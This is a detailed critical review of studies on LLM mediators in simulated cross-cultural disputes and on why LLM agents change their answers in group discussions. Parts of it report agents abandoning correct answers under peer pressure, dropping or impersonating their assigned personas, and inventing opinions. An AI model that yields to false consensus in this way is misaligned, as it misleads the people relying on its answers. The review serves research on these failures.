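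The first three stages are ethnocentric, because the person treats one culture as the standard for all. The last three are "ethnorelative". Bennett writes that acceptance, one of these later stages, "does not mean agreement". A person at this stage may judge a custom harshly, as long as they don't do so automatically because it is foreign. The scale therefore separates respect from agreement, which most measures of dialogue don't do.

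Lee and colleagues infer Bennett's stages from single remarks, which is open to the objection that the stages describe a lasting way of perceiving other people. They acknowledge this and treat each turn as a momentary expression of a stage. Bennett's own work gives this approach some support. *The Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity for Experiencing Otherness* (Bennett, 2025) reports that raters with minimal training sorted interview statements into the stages consistently, and recommends thinking of the stages as probability distributions along a continuum.

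But in the theory, each stage also builds on the one before. In one of the three dialogues that Lee and colleagues print in full, a Mongolian student called Omar goes from Denial to Acceptance in consecutive turns, skipping two stages. This is hard to reconcile with a slow development of perception, and suggests that the labels mostly reflect how a remark is worded. Bennett also criticises a popular questionnaire for treating sensitivity as an inner quantity that people have more or less of. Lee and colleagues go further by assuming that the six stages are equally far apart.

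### How a dialogue is made

The scenarios come from SocialCC, and GPT-4o mini wrote the dialogues. Each agent receives a background, a value that its country supposedly holds, and two goals. One goal is practical, and the other leads to a disagreement about values. In one dialogue, Ryan, a geologist from Cyprus, and Mia, an architect from Singapore, are choosing a housewarming gift for their friend Laura. Ryan asks whether it's good that some of Laura's new neighbours drink heavily.

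At a randomly chosen turn, the program gives the current speaker a one-time instruction to voice the disagreement in the style of Denial, Defense or Minimization. For Denial and Minimization, the instruction includes phrases the agent has to use. Mia gets this instruction on the sixth turn, and her style is Defense. She tells Ryan "that's not how it works", and that her culture considers heavy drinking "immature and irresponsible". If nobody intervenes, the two argue until Mia finishes with "GOOD BYE!" The instructions tell every agent to end with those words, so they aren't evidence that she is storming out.

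The program creates the mediated version by discarding everything after the sixth turn and inserting a mediator's message to both speakers. The mediator says that they both want the best for Laura, then asks what makes a good neighbour. The agents continue from there, and an LLM judge assigns a stage to every turn. It labels all four of Ryan and Mia's remaining turns Acceptance. Mia still disapproves of heavy drinking, but her reason is now that a good neighbour puts other people's comfort first.

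The mediator's instructions depend on the stage. With Denial, it should gently draw attention to a cultural difference the speakers have missed. With Defense, it should avoid contrasts and stress common concerns. With Minimization, it should show the speakers that what they consider universal is particular to their own group. Stressing common concerns may calm Mia, but it would confirm the belief of someone in Minimization that people are all the same.

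The speakers' instructions also state that their values never change. They forbid phrases such as "You've convinced me" and "I see your point now", and tell an agent under pressure to change the subject. The study therefore cannot measure value drift. One advantage is that a score can't improve because a speaker simply gave in. But an agent can't act on a good reason either, so the mediator cannot lead the speakers to a better conclusion about heavy drinkers. The agents also lose one of the ordinary ways of showing that they understood. Ryan gets as close as the rules allow when he says he sees Mia's point "about wanting a respectful environment".

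### Two measures of change

For each turn, the judge gives a probability to each of the six stages. The first measure, *trajectory AUC* (area under the curve), uses only the likeliest stage. It subtracts the speaker's stage just before the intervention from the stage at each later point, then averages this progress over the rest of the conversation:

AUC = ∫₀¹ p(τ) dτ

Here p is the progress in stages, and τ is time, rescaled so that the remaining conversation has length 1. Suppose progress at five evenly spaced points is 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2. Straight lines between the points create four sections with average heights of 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 2, each a quarter wide, so the AUC is 1.5. The AUC is higher when a change comes early and persists, so a speaker whose progress was 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2 would score only 0.25 despite ending at the same stage.

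The second measure, the *signed Wasserstein distance*, uses the full probabilities, so it can detect a shift too small to change the likeliest stage. It asks how much probability has to move, and how many stages, to turn the distribution before the intervention into the one after it:

W = sign(mean after − mean before) · Σᵢ |F_before(i) − F_after(i)|

F(i) is the probability of being at stage i or lower, and the sum runs over stages 0 to 4. Suppose the judge first gives Defense 80% and Minimization 20%, or (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0). Afterwards it gives Defense 10%, Minimization 20% and Acceptance 70%, or (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0, 0). A probability of 0.7 has moved up two stages, so the distance is 1.4. The average stage has risen from 1.2 to 2.6, so the score is positive. Both measures run from −5 to 5.

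Because the score is only the sign of the change in average stage, it can miss a large shift in the judge's probabilities. If the judge puts all its probability on Minimization beforehand and splits it equally between Defense and Acceptance afterwards, the average stage is 2 both times and the score is zero. A slightly uneven split is enough to change the score to +1 (51% on Acceptance and 49% on Defense) or −1 (the reverse).

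Trajectory AUC has a different problem: it can count a worsening conversation as progress. In Omar's dialogue, he and Kelly, an American, are choosing a present for a friend. She wants champagne, and he wants a cashmere scarf, which would make his parents proud. When the program tells Omar to express Denial, he says they should "live and let live". Without a mediator, he ends his next turn by refusing to change his mind, which the judge labels Defense. Lee and colleagues say that the conversation "worsens", but moving from Denial to Defense is a step forward on their scale. That's an odd way to score a mediator, though it is faithful to Bennett, who thinks people in Defense perceive others more fully than people in Denial do.

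### What counts as Acceptance

Speakers almost never get past Acceptance. Of roughly 30,000 labelled turns, 23 were labelled Adaptation and none Integration. Lee and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, since people seldom reach the highest stages in one conversation. The ban on changing position may contribute, because it discourages agents from arguing from the other person's point of view. Because the stages above Acceptance are so rare, a speaker who starts in Denial can usually gain three stages and one who starts in Minimization only one, so average scores depend on the mix of starting points.

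The judge can assign the Acceptance label on weak evidence. In the mediated version of Omar's dialogue, the mediator asks him what the scarf symbolises in his tradition. He answers that in his culture such a gift shows appreciation, and that his parents would be happy to see him honour their values. Lee and colleagues call this "the textbook Acceptance form", but Omar is explaining his own culture because the mediator asked him to, and he doesn't mention Kelly or her reasons for wanting champagne. The judge can also assign Adaptation, the next stage up, too readily. In the unmediated version of the quarrel about neighbours, Ryan gets one of the rare Adaptation labels for repeating that Cypriots like a lively atmosphere.

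Lee and colleagues had people check the labels and scores in several ways. Annotators agreed with 72.6% of 117 labels for the ethnocentric stages (from 57.9% for Denial to 82.1% for Minimization) and with 73.3% of 60 Acceptance labels. The researchers compare these figures with the one in three expected from choosing among three stages at random. But the annotators saw each label and said whether they agreed, which is easier than picking a stage themselves, and a person inclined to agree would approve most labels.

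Comparisons between mediations are more informative. Seven annotators read 93 pairs of mediated conversations and preferred the higher-scoring one in 72% of them. In another test, six people rated 30 interventions, half with high AUC and half with low, on whether the mediator's message would lead them to see the other speaker's view as "real, legitimate, and equally valid", which is the study's own definition of Acceptance. The rank correlation between these ratings and AUC, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.64. It fell to 0.37 when the question was whether the message had helped the speakers understand each other's positions. On this question the high group averaged 3.62 out of 5 and the low group 3.31, a small difference given that their AUCs were almost four stages apart. Picking cases from the two extremes also tends to raise a correlation. The measure evidently tracks talk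 that sounds like Acceptance much more closely than it tracks mutual understanding.

The published label counts contain errors. The three rows for conflict turns add up to 1,662, about one per dialogue, but the printed subtotal is 3,031. The rows for later turns add up to 13,826, but the printed subtotal is 13,376. Using the correct sum slightly lowers the share of Acceptance among later turns, from 56.6% to 54.8%.

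A larger puzzle is that the table counts 30,000 turns, while 1,661 dialogues of about ten turns each would contain only about 17,000. The table probably counts more than one version of many dialogues, perhaps including those without a mediator. Lee and colleagues use the share of Acceptance to show how often mediation succeeds, but it can't show that if the table counts dialogues this way.

### When to step in

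Lee and colleagues asked six models to pick the turn at which a mediator should intervene in each evaluation dialogue. The correct answer was the turn with the injected conflict, which was always between the third and the eighth, so a random guess within that range would be right about 16.7% of the time. In one version of the test, the model read the whole dialogue and named a turn. In the other, it reasoned step by step after every turn and decided whether to speak or wait.

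| Model | Correct, whole dialogue | Too early, whole dialogue | Correct, turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 64.2% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 66.7% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 12.6% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 66.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 84.3% | 5.7% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 11.3% | 79.9% | 18.2% |

The paper reports accuracy below 33% and calls it barely better than chance, but three of the models scored about twice the chance rate. The tasks differ, so the lower scores in the last column aren't evidence that reasoning is harmful. A model that decides turn by turn can't see later turns, and one false alarm ends its attempt.

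The researchers attribute the failures to a *positional prior*, a habit of choosing early turns whatever they contain. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the third turn in 82% of dialogues and Gemma 2 9B in 76%. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen turns contained fewer of the phrases that mark the ethnocentric stages than the other turns did. (The appendix also states that the correct answers were spread over six turns with 25–28% on each, which would add up to at least 150%.)

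A model that picks the third turn may be identifying where the disagreement starts, which is another possible explanation for the early answers. In both the champagne and the heavy-drinking dialogues, the disagreement about values begins at that turn, well before the official conflict at the eighth and sixth turns respectively. By the study's own labels, 84% of the turns before the conflict already touch on the disagreement. The third turn is still the wrong answer, since the task is to find where the disagreement hardens, but choosing it doesn't show that the model's answer was unrelated to the content. Adding a few neutral turns at the beginning would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that chooses only by position would still pick the third turn, while one that tracks the disagreement would pick a later one.

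### What to say

The same six models then wrote the mediator's message at the conflict turn, with and without the stage-specific advice. An LLM judge also rated from 1 to 5 how well each message followed that advice.

| Model | AUC, no advice | AUC, with advice | Follows advice, not given it | Follows advice, given it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.44 | 1.54 | 3.34 | 4.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.28 | 1.48 | 3.75 | 5.00 |
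| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.25 | 1.45 | 3.81 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 3.34 | 3.20 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | 3.20 | 3.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 4.51 | 3.57 |

The data set's own mediator messages averaged 1.64. The advice raised AUC slightly for every model. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Llama followed it almost perfectly and gained only 0.20, so either the advice has a small effect or the measure captures little of its effect. The differences between models are much larger than the gains from the advice. Oddly, Llama 3.1 8B's messages matched the advice less well when the model was given it.

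To find out why models do worse without the advice, Lee and colleagues trained *probes* on three of the open models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, in this case the speaker's stage. Just before the model began its message, probes identified the stage almost perfectly with the advice and about 95% of the time without it. After the message, their accuracy was still 99% with the advice, but without it, accuracy fell from a peak of 96% in the middle layers to 83% in the last. The researchers conclude that the models encode the stage but fail to retain it as they write, which they call an "elicitation failure".

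The probe results support a weaker claim than that. The prompt with the advice names the stage, so a probe can detect it from that wording alone. Even without the advice, the conflict turn often contains set phrases such as "live and let live", and a model can recognise such a phrase without being able to respond well to the person who used it. The results for Gemma 2 9B also count against fading information as the main cause of weak messages, because the advice completely restored the stage information in the model's last layers but its messages got no better. A direct test would be to strengthen the stage signal inside the model while it writes and check whether its messages improve.

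### What fine-tuning changed

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the three smaller open models on 1,503 mediated dialogues. The models learned to decide after each turn whether to speak and, if so, what to write. Their accuracy in deciding when to speak rose to 98.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 96.9% for Gemma 2 9B and 91.8% for Phi-3.5 mini.

The models may have learned to recognise the phrasing of the injected conflict turn. To rule out memorised templates, the researchers retrained the models with parts of the data withheld. Without the most common scenario texts, or without one of the survey questions, the two larger models still scored at least 95% on the withheld dialogues. However, the conflict turns in those dialogues were written to the same instructions as those in the training data, so their phrasing may have been similar. When the researchers withheld every scenario involving China, Canada or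 Japan, accuracy fell to between 79% and 84% for the larger models and to 39% for Phi. They attribute this to missing cultural knowledge, but the split also removed 905 of the 1,661 scenarios from the training data.

The effect on the speakers is less clear. For Gemma and Phi, average AUC fell after training. Lee and colleagues convincingly attribute this to the untrained models often stepping in before the conflict. When that happened, the program never injected the conflict, and the agents kept chatting peacefully. Gemma's mistimed interventions had an average AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.66 for well-timed ones.

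This explanation weakens the other results. If an AUC near 1 can arise without a conflict to mediate, a score of 0.7 or 1.5 can't by itself be credited to the mediator. The instruction to be difficult lasts for only one turn, so a speaker might well soften afterwards anyway. The study doesn't report average scores for conversations without a mediator, which are needed to isolate the mediator's effect.

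To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only dialogues in which a model had intervened at the right turn both before and after training. AUC rose by 0.16 for Llama, 0.18 for Gemma and 0.06 for Phi, but with samples of 52, 34 and 17, all three increases could be due to chance. Llama and Gemma followed the stage-specific advice much better after training, with ratings rising from 2.90 to 4.69 and from 3.06 to 4.21. Training therefore taught both models when to speak and what sort of thing to say, but there is no firm evidence that the speakers responded any better.

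The selection of training examples also limits the conclusions they support. For each dialogue, GPT-4o mini wrote a second intervention without the advice, and the researchers kept the example only if the advised intervention scored higher on both measures. The advised interventions in the kept examples had an average advantage of 0.70 in AUC, but that is a result of the selection. In 87% of these examples, the two interventions also came at different turns, so timing may explain part of the advantage. The evaluation set is more representative because the researchers did not filter it, and only 41 of its 158 interventions would have met the same condition.

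### Disputes with a comparison, and disputes between people

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, include the missing comparison by running every conflict both with and without a mediator. They adapted 40 scenarios from real public disputes, keeping only those that agents had failed to settle on their own in three attempts. In some runs, the agents have a Korean, American or Chinese identity based on Hofstede's six scores. The mediator sees the background and the conversation but not the parties' private aims. Its score is the share of the remaining disagreement that it removes:

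gain = 100 · (S_with − S_without) / (1 − S_without)

S is the level of agreement at the end, from 0 to 1. If the parties reach 0.4 alone and 0.6 with help, the gain is 33, because the help closed 33% of the gap to full agreement. The best of eight leading models, from a newer generation than those in CC-Mediation, closed only about a third of the gap. Yun and colleagues also handle timing more flexibly. Whenever agreement drops by at least 0.1, they measure how soon the mediator responds, so a conversation can have several right moments to intervene or none. But their score measures agreement, so a mediator could raise it by wearing one side down, which CC-Mediation's measure, despite its faults, doesn't reward.

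In both studies, every party is an agent. The largest multicultural source of human disputes is the KODIS corpus, which Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) collected from 4,061 people in over 75 countries. Participants play a buyer and a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey for a sick nephew. Each side has read a different version of events and believes the other has posted an insulting review. They can bargain over a refund, the two reviews and an apology, with up to $3 at stake. The published counts imply that 1,315 pairs came from the same country and 341 from different countries, while the remaining 749 people argued with GPT-4.

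KODIS includes a test of understanding that needs no LLM judge. Before the dispute, participants divide 100 points among the issues according to how much each matters to them. Afterwards, they rank the issues as they think their opponent would, and researchers can compare this ranking with the opponent's real priorities. A seller who repeatedly said "I understand" would still fail if she thought the buyer wanted money when he wanted an apology. The same test would work for agents with hidden priorities.

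People in these disputes were free to give way, and most pairs settled. About 18% of the disputes ended with someone walking out, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of ordinary bargaining. Hale and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the emotion in each message and found that anger grew as the two sides responded to each other. Buyers tended to start angrier. In the disputes that failed, sellers answered with anger and buyers became angrier, whereas in those that ended in agreement, sellers mostly did not respond in kind. In CC-Mediation, the hostile turn comes from an instruction rather than from what the other speaker has just said, so a mediator there has no escalating exchange of anger to interrupt.

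The corpus also gives a reason to be careful with automatic judges. Hale and colleagues fitted a statistical model to disputes between Americans, using GPT-4o's emotion ratings to predict how people felt about the outcome. The model explained 24% of the variation among other American pairs, 14% among Mexican pairs and 5% among South African pairs. Either GPT-4o misreads emotion in some countries or emotion plays a different part there, and the researchers can't tell which. The judge in CC-Mediation could have the same problem, because it looks for the same signs of Defense, such as "actually" and "in our way", whatever the speaker's country.

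KODIS covers only one consumer dispute, acted out in English by paid strangers, and the issue is a refund rather than a clash of values. It still provides a human baseline for simulations. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) and *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) both compare disputes between agents with 248 of its human dialogues. Nobody has yet collected a comparable set of human arguments about matters such as parents' pride or heavy drinking.

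Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, used the jersey quarrel to test mediators on people. In their experiment, 164 people played the seller against a buyer played by GPT-4o, with an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene after every message, and GPT-5 wrote a message when the rating was above seven out of ten. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones did, and more often suggested trade-offs. The evidence that they led to better deals for both sides was weaker. Both the AI and human mediators could see what each party wanted most, which few real mediators can. All the participants lived in the United States, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a mediator would do as well between people who differ about what is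 worth quarrelling over.

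## Why agents change their minds

The speakers in CC-Mediation had instructions never to change position. Most group discussions between agents have no such rule, and agents often finish with a different answer from the one they started with. In one example from Baltaji and colleagues' 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, agents debated whether to admit Ukraine to the European Union within ten years. Each agent first answered alone. The agents playing a Bulgarian, a Slovak, a Pole and a Spaniard were in favour, and the agent playing an Italian was opposed. In the debate, the Bulgarian agent argued that membership would bring stability, growth and security. The Italian agent replied that Ukraine was corrupt and politically unstable, that admitting it could provoke Russia, and that existing members were tired of enlargement. Another agent then argued in favour, and the Polish agent summed up.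 When the agents answered alone again, the Italian agent was also in favour.

The arguments for admission may have persuaded it, but the transcript fits other explanations equally well.

### Four causes of a changed answer

A changed answer can have at least four causes, and each needs its own test.

- *Instability* means that the agent would have changed its answer without any discussion, because language models choose their output partly at random and react to small differences in wording. The test is a *self-reflection control*, in which a researcher asks the agent to reconsider without showing it any other agent's answer.
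- *Conformity* means that the agent moves to a position because others hold it, not because of their reasons. The test is to show the agent the others' answers without their arguments.
- *Persuasion by reasons* means that an argument made the difference. The agent should keep its answer when it sees only the others' positions, and change it when it also sees their arguments.
- *Loss of the persona* means that the agent stops representing the person in its instructions and answers as the model would without them. A researcher can check whether the changed answers move towards the ones the model gives with no persona.

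The question about Ukraine had only two options, so the Italian agent could change its answer only by joining the majority. If GPT-3.5 answers in favour of admission when it has no persona, gradually losing the persona would have led the agent to the same answer as a convincing argument.

Researchers can also build conformity into the instructions. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in each group privately opposed a policy, and their prompt included the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in." Between 55% and 65% conformed, regardless of group size. Given that prompt, the result is mainly evidence that GPT-4o mini often follows instructions.

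### Five national personas in a group

In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, a longer version of the same study, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) took a first close look at such changes among national personas. The questions, on international relations, came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. A program put each question to the available national personas separately and dropped those whose answers did not fit their country's survey results. At least for the question being asked, this screening avoided the early failures that Atif and colleagues later found in more than half of their personas.

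The program then put five agents in a group. Another agent, the chat manager, chose who spoke next and reported the group's answer at the end. The agents had instructions to defend their own perspective in a debate in one version of the task, and to collaborate in the other. Afterwards each agent answered the question again, alone. An agent's *private answer* is an answer it gives alone, before or after the discussion.

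To describe how divided a group was at the start, the researchers used *Shannon entropy*, a measure of variety:

S = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

Here p(o) is the share of the five agents who gave answer o, and the sum runs over the different answers. If everyone agrees, the entropy is 0. An even split between two answers would give exactly 1 bit. For a 4–1 split, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2:

S = 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.72 bits

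For a 3–2 split, they are 0.6 and 0.4:

S = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.97 bits

Five different answers give the maximum of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The table shows how often private answers changed for five of the seven possible splits.

| Split | Entropy (bits) | Agents | Changed after debate | Of these, matched the group's answer | Changed after collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
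| 5 | 0 | All five | 14.53% | 59.78% | 13.03% |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | The lone dissenter | 45.95% | 88.24% | 51.34% |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | The other four | 31.26% | 67.87% | 27.91% |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | The minority of two | 43.54% | 79.12% | 42.45% |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | The majority of three | 31.30% | 69.23% | 37.95% |
| 3–1–1 | 1.37 | The two single dissenters | 54.55% | 76.19% | 56.16% |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 2.32 | All five | 74.39% | 69.67% | 71.52% |

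After a debate, 45.95% of lone dissenters had changed their private answer, and 88.24% of those who changed now gave the group's answer, which works out to 41% of all lone dissenters. By the same calculation, the share is 42% for the single dissenters in a 3–1–1 split and 52% when all five agents started with different answers, although Baltaji and colleagues describe lone dissenters as the most likely to change and align with the group. The 88.24% also depends on the number of options, because on a two-option question such as the one about Ukraine, a dissenter who changes can only switch to the majority's original answer.

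Among lone dissenters who kept their answer, 46.67% were in groups that reported the same answer. That is about a quarter of all lone dissenters, and it supports the researchers' claim that group answers can reflect minority views.

Even agents in groups that were unanimous beforehand changed 14.53% of their private answers after a debate. The percentages also imply that at least a fifth of these agents were in groups that reported an answer no member had given before the debate. Baltaji and colleagues take new answers as a sign that discussion generates ideas, but acknowledge that the agents that summarised replies and reported the group's answer sometimes made mistakes.

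Agents change their answers more often as entropy rises. They may be more open-minded in diverse groups, but the questions could also explain the pattern. A group can give five different answers only if the question has at least five options, and extra options give an agent more ways to change. Questions that divide the personas may also be those on which GPT-3.5 is least certain. Either effect would produce more changes in divided groups even if the agents had never talked.

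The researchers also looked for agents that said one thing in the discussion and another in private, as people under social pressure do. Lone dissenters who kept their private answer gave a different one during the debate at an average rate of 0.73, although the figure in the text is about half the time. The rate was higher, 0.84, in unanimous groups, where agents had no disagreement to give in to, so most of the mismatch must have another source. It may come from sorting free text into the survey's options. In the printed debate, agents end with "My answer: Accept", though the choices were "Favor" and "Oppose".

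### The first speaker

The agent that opened a discussion had more influence on the group's answer than any other. Groups often converged on its opinion, though less often in debates than in collaborations, and less often when opinions were more divided. The chat manager chooses the speaking order, so it has a good deal of influence over the result. If the Italian agent had spoken first about Ukraine, the group might have reported a different answer.

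First speakers also tended to depart from their private answer in their opening statement, when they had only the question, the new instructions and the identities of the other participants. They changed their answer more often in groups with higher entropy, and they tended to move towards the answer that most of the group had given in private. Baltaji and colleagues conclude that naming the participants is enough to put pressure on the speaker, which infers the others' views from their nationalities.

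The design does not establish that the other participants' names change what an agent says. The opening statement is the agent's second answer to the same question, given in response to a different prompt, so some answers would probably change even without any names. A speaker whose first answer was unusual would tend to move towards the more common one by chance. Changing only the list of participants, while keeping the same speaker and question, would show whether the names have an effect. They do if, for example, the Italian agent opposes Ukraine's admission before four Hungarians but supports it before four Poles.

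### The comparison with Asch

Baltaji and colleagues compare their results with the best-known conformity experiments, run by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the basic design. Eight people sat in a row and said aloud which of several lines matched another in length. Seven were actors, who gave the same obviously wrong answer on most of the 18 trials. Another 37 volunteers wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, and under 0.7% of those answers were wrong. Real participants facing a majority of three were wrong 33.3% of the time, and larger majorities had no greater effect.

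Having an ally helps people resist a majority much more than it helps GPT-3.5 agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that a single ally who gave the correct answer cut people's rate of conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. After a debate, GPT-3.5 agents in a minority of two changed their answers 43.54% of the time, compared with 45.95% for lone dissenters.

However, the two experiments measured different things. Asch recorded what people said in public about something they could plainly see. The agent experiment recorded private answers to questions of opinion, after a discussion full of arguments. An agent might change its private answer because it had heard a good reason, and having an ally would not prevent that.

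In a design closer to Asch's, Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open models a question with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when asked to reason first. Conformity rose to 16.7% when the seven were labelled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Even a meaningless division into Group Blue and Group Green had an effect. A participant from the majority's group who gave the correct answer made no significant difference.

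These experiments did not use nationalities, but a cultural persona is also a group label. Agents in the Ukraine debate begin statements with phrases such as "As the Bulgarian agent". An agent might therefore discount a foreigner's argument, or accept a compatriot's, simply because of the speaker's nationality. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same argument attributed to speakers of different nationalities.

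Baltaji and colleagues suggest that an agent may not separate its own role from the conversation as people do. The other speakers' opinions are more text in its prompt, and each may influence the answer roughly in proportion to how often it appears. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested a related idea on six small open models, using questions with correct answers. After a model answered correctly, they inserted six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer. The model then gave a wrong answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% when it was only asked to check its work. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the rate to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. In models of this size, much of the apparent deference to a group is a response to repeated text.

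People who conform also often do so only in public, whereas agents can privately accept a claim without endorsing it in public. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) follows false claims through groups of agents. Agents whose private answer was false publicly hedged on the claim or ignored it in 57.8% of their turns. Hiding which earlier messages were an agent's own barely changed these private answers, so a wish to be consistent does not explain them. The answers were not just summaries of the chat either, since some agents answered correctly but still reported that the group had settled on the falsehood. The study concludes that the false answers reflect conformity to the consensus an agent perceives.

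### Lost personas and invented opinions

In the Ukraine debate, the agent playing a Spaniard argued for admission after the Italian agent had spoken, but it began, "As the French agent, I would like to add". The group had no French agent, and the French persona had opposed admission when it answered alone. The Polish agent then listed a "French Agent" in its summary and left out the Spanish one.

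Baltaji and colleagues call this *impersonation*, and found it by searching for messages in which an agent named the wrong nationality. They call it *confabulation* when an agent privately gives an answer after the discussion that it had not given before and that nobody had proposed. The two versions of the study report very different rates.

| | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, longer version (share of messages) | 0.018% | about 0.5% |
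| Impersonation, workshop version (share of messages) | 3.12% | 0.26% |
| Invented opinions, longer version (share of final answers) | 1.1% | 1.64% |
| Invented opinions, workshop version (share of final answers) | 15.59% | 8.85% |

According to the abstracts of both versions, agents are less constant when told to debate than when told to collaborate. The workshop version's figures support this, as impersonation and invented opinions were more common in debates, and private answers changed more often after debates in 11 of the 12 categories of agent. In the longer version, impersonation and invented opinions were rarer in debates, and private answers changed more often after debates in only seven of the 12 categories. Its tables contradict its abstract, and the study as a whole provides no reliable evidence that debate makes personas less stable.

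The other figures also differ between versions. In the workshop version, 53.46% of lone dissenters changed their answer after a debate, but only about half of those who changed adopted the group's answer. Even in unanimous groups, 28.99% of agents changed theirs. In both versions, a substantial share of agents changed their answers whether or not their group disagreed, but how much more often they changed when it did is uncertain.

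Counting how often agents state the wrong nationality finds only the most obvious losses of persona, because an agent can keep calling itself Italian while giving the answer the model would give without a persona. Invented opinions don't have to involve the persona. On a multiple-choice question, an agent invents an opinion when it picks an option that nobody had chosen, and this could happen simply because its answers are unstable.

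Later work suggests that agents still lose their roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about transactions, and measured how often agents dropped their role and echoed their partner. The rate reached 70% for some combinations of model and subject, and was still 32.8% for advanced reasoning models. Echoing appeared as conversations grew longer, at seven or more turns per agent. Requiring structured responses at certain points reduced the rate to 9%. In a cultural discussion, an agent that echoes its partner might seem to have come to agree.

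### Asking again without the discussion

The experiment with national personas had no self-reflection control. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, supply one, though for factual questions and without personas. They gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. For 1,040 of these, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its original answer:

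- under self-reflection, the agent saw only its own earlier answer and a request to reconsider;
- under the stance-only condition, it also saw the other four agents' answers;
- under full reasoning, it saw both their answers and their explanations.

Agents changed 36.98% of their answers after self-reflection alone, 46.85% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.56% when they also saw the others' reasoning. Most of the change therefore occurs without discussion, though a study with only the last condition might credit discussion with all of it. Of the changes made when agents saw only the others' answers, 55.1% came from agents that also changed their answer to the same question under self-reflection, though not always to the same option.

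Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer under self-reflection but adopted a peer's answer when shown only stances, without reasoning. Of the 3,277 answers that were stable under self-reflection, 960 (29.30%) met this definition. In another 487 cases, the agent adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning, which is the closest the experiment comes to persuasion by reasons.

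| What the agent responded to | Changes | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| The others' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents made the most corrections per new error when they reconsidered alone, while seeing the others' reasoning led to about as many new errors as corrections. One reason is that 49.2% of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone had no peer with the correct answer. When Hao and colleagues looked only at cases where a correction was possible and controlled for how many peers shared the agent's first answer, agents were more likely to adopt correct answers than wrong ones, by more than eight percentage points.

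Reading the others' reasoning made the average agent more accurate on the disputed questions than self-reflection did (45.87% against 42.17%), but it did not improve the group's majority vote. Across all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, up from 76.22% at the start. Compared with self-reflection, reading the others' reasoning turned 107 wrong majority answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones. It also used 57% more tokens, the units of text that models process. The result applies to copies of one model and a single round of exchange.

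The 29.30% probably also includes some instability. Hao and colleagues gave each agent only one chance to change its mind by itself, and an agent that kept its answer might have changed it if asked again. Some of these changes would match a peer's answer by coincidence. Repeating the self-reflection request several times would give a better estimate of how many.

### Reasons, or text that looks like reasons

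An agent that changes its answer only after reading an explanation may have responded to the explanation's form. Hao and colleagues examined this by choosing 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed especially susceptible and presenting one peer's wrong answer in four ways. The figures show how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
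|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that the answer was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that sounded like reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The general text contained nothing specific to the question. One example called the option "a reasonable and appropriate choice" that fits the overall context. Such text persuaded GPT-4o more often than a plain assertion did, but persuaded DeepSeek less often. All three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when the argument was specific, so an argument's content affects whether models accept it, but a specific argument can still be wrong. The messages also differed in length, and the selection of cases may exaggerate how gullible GPT-4o is compared with the other two models.

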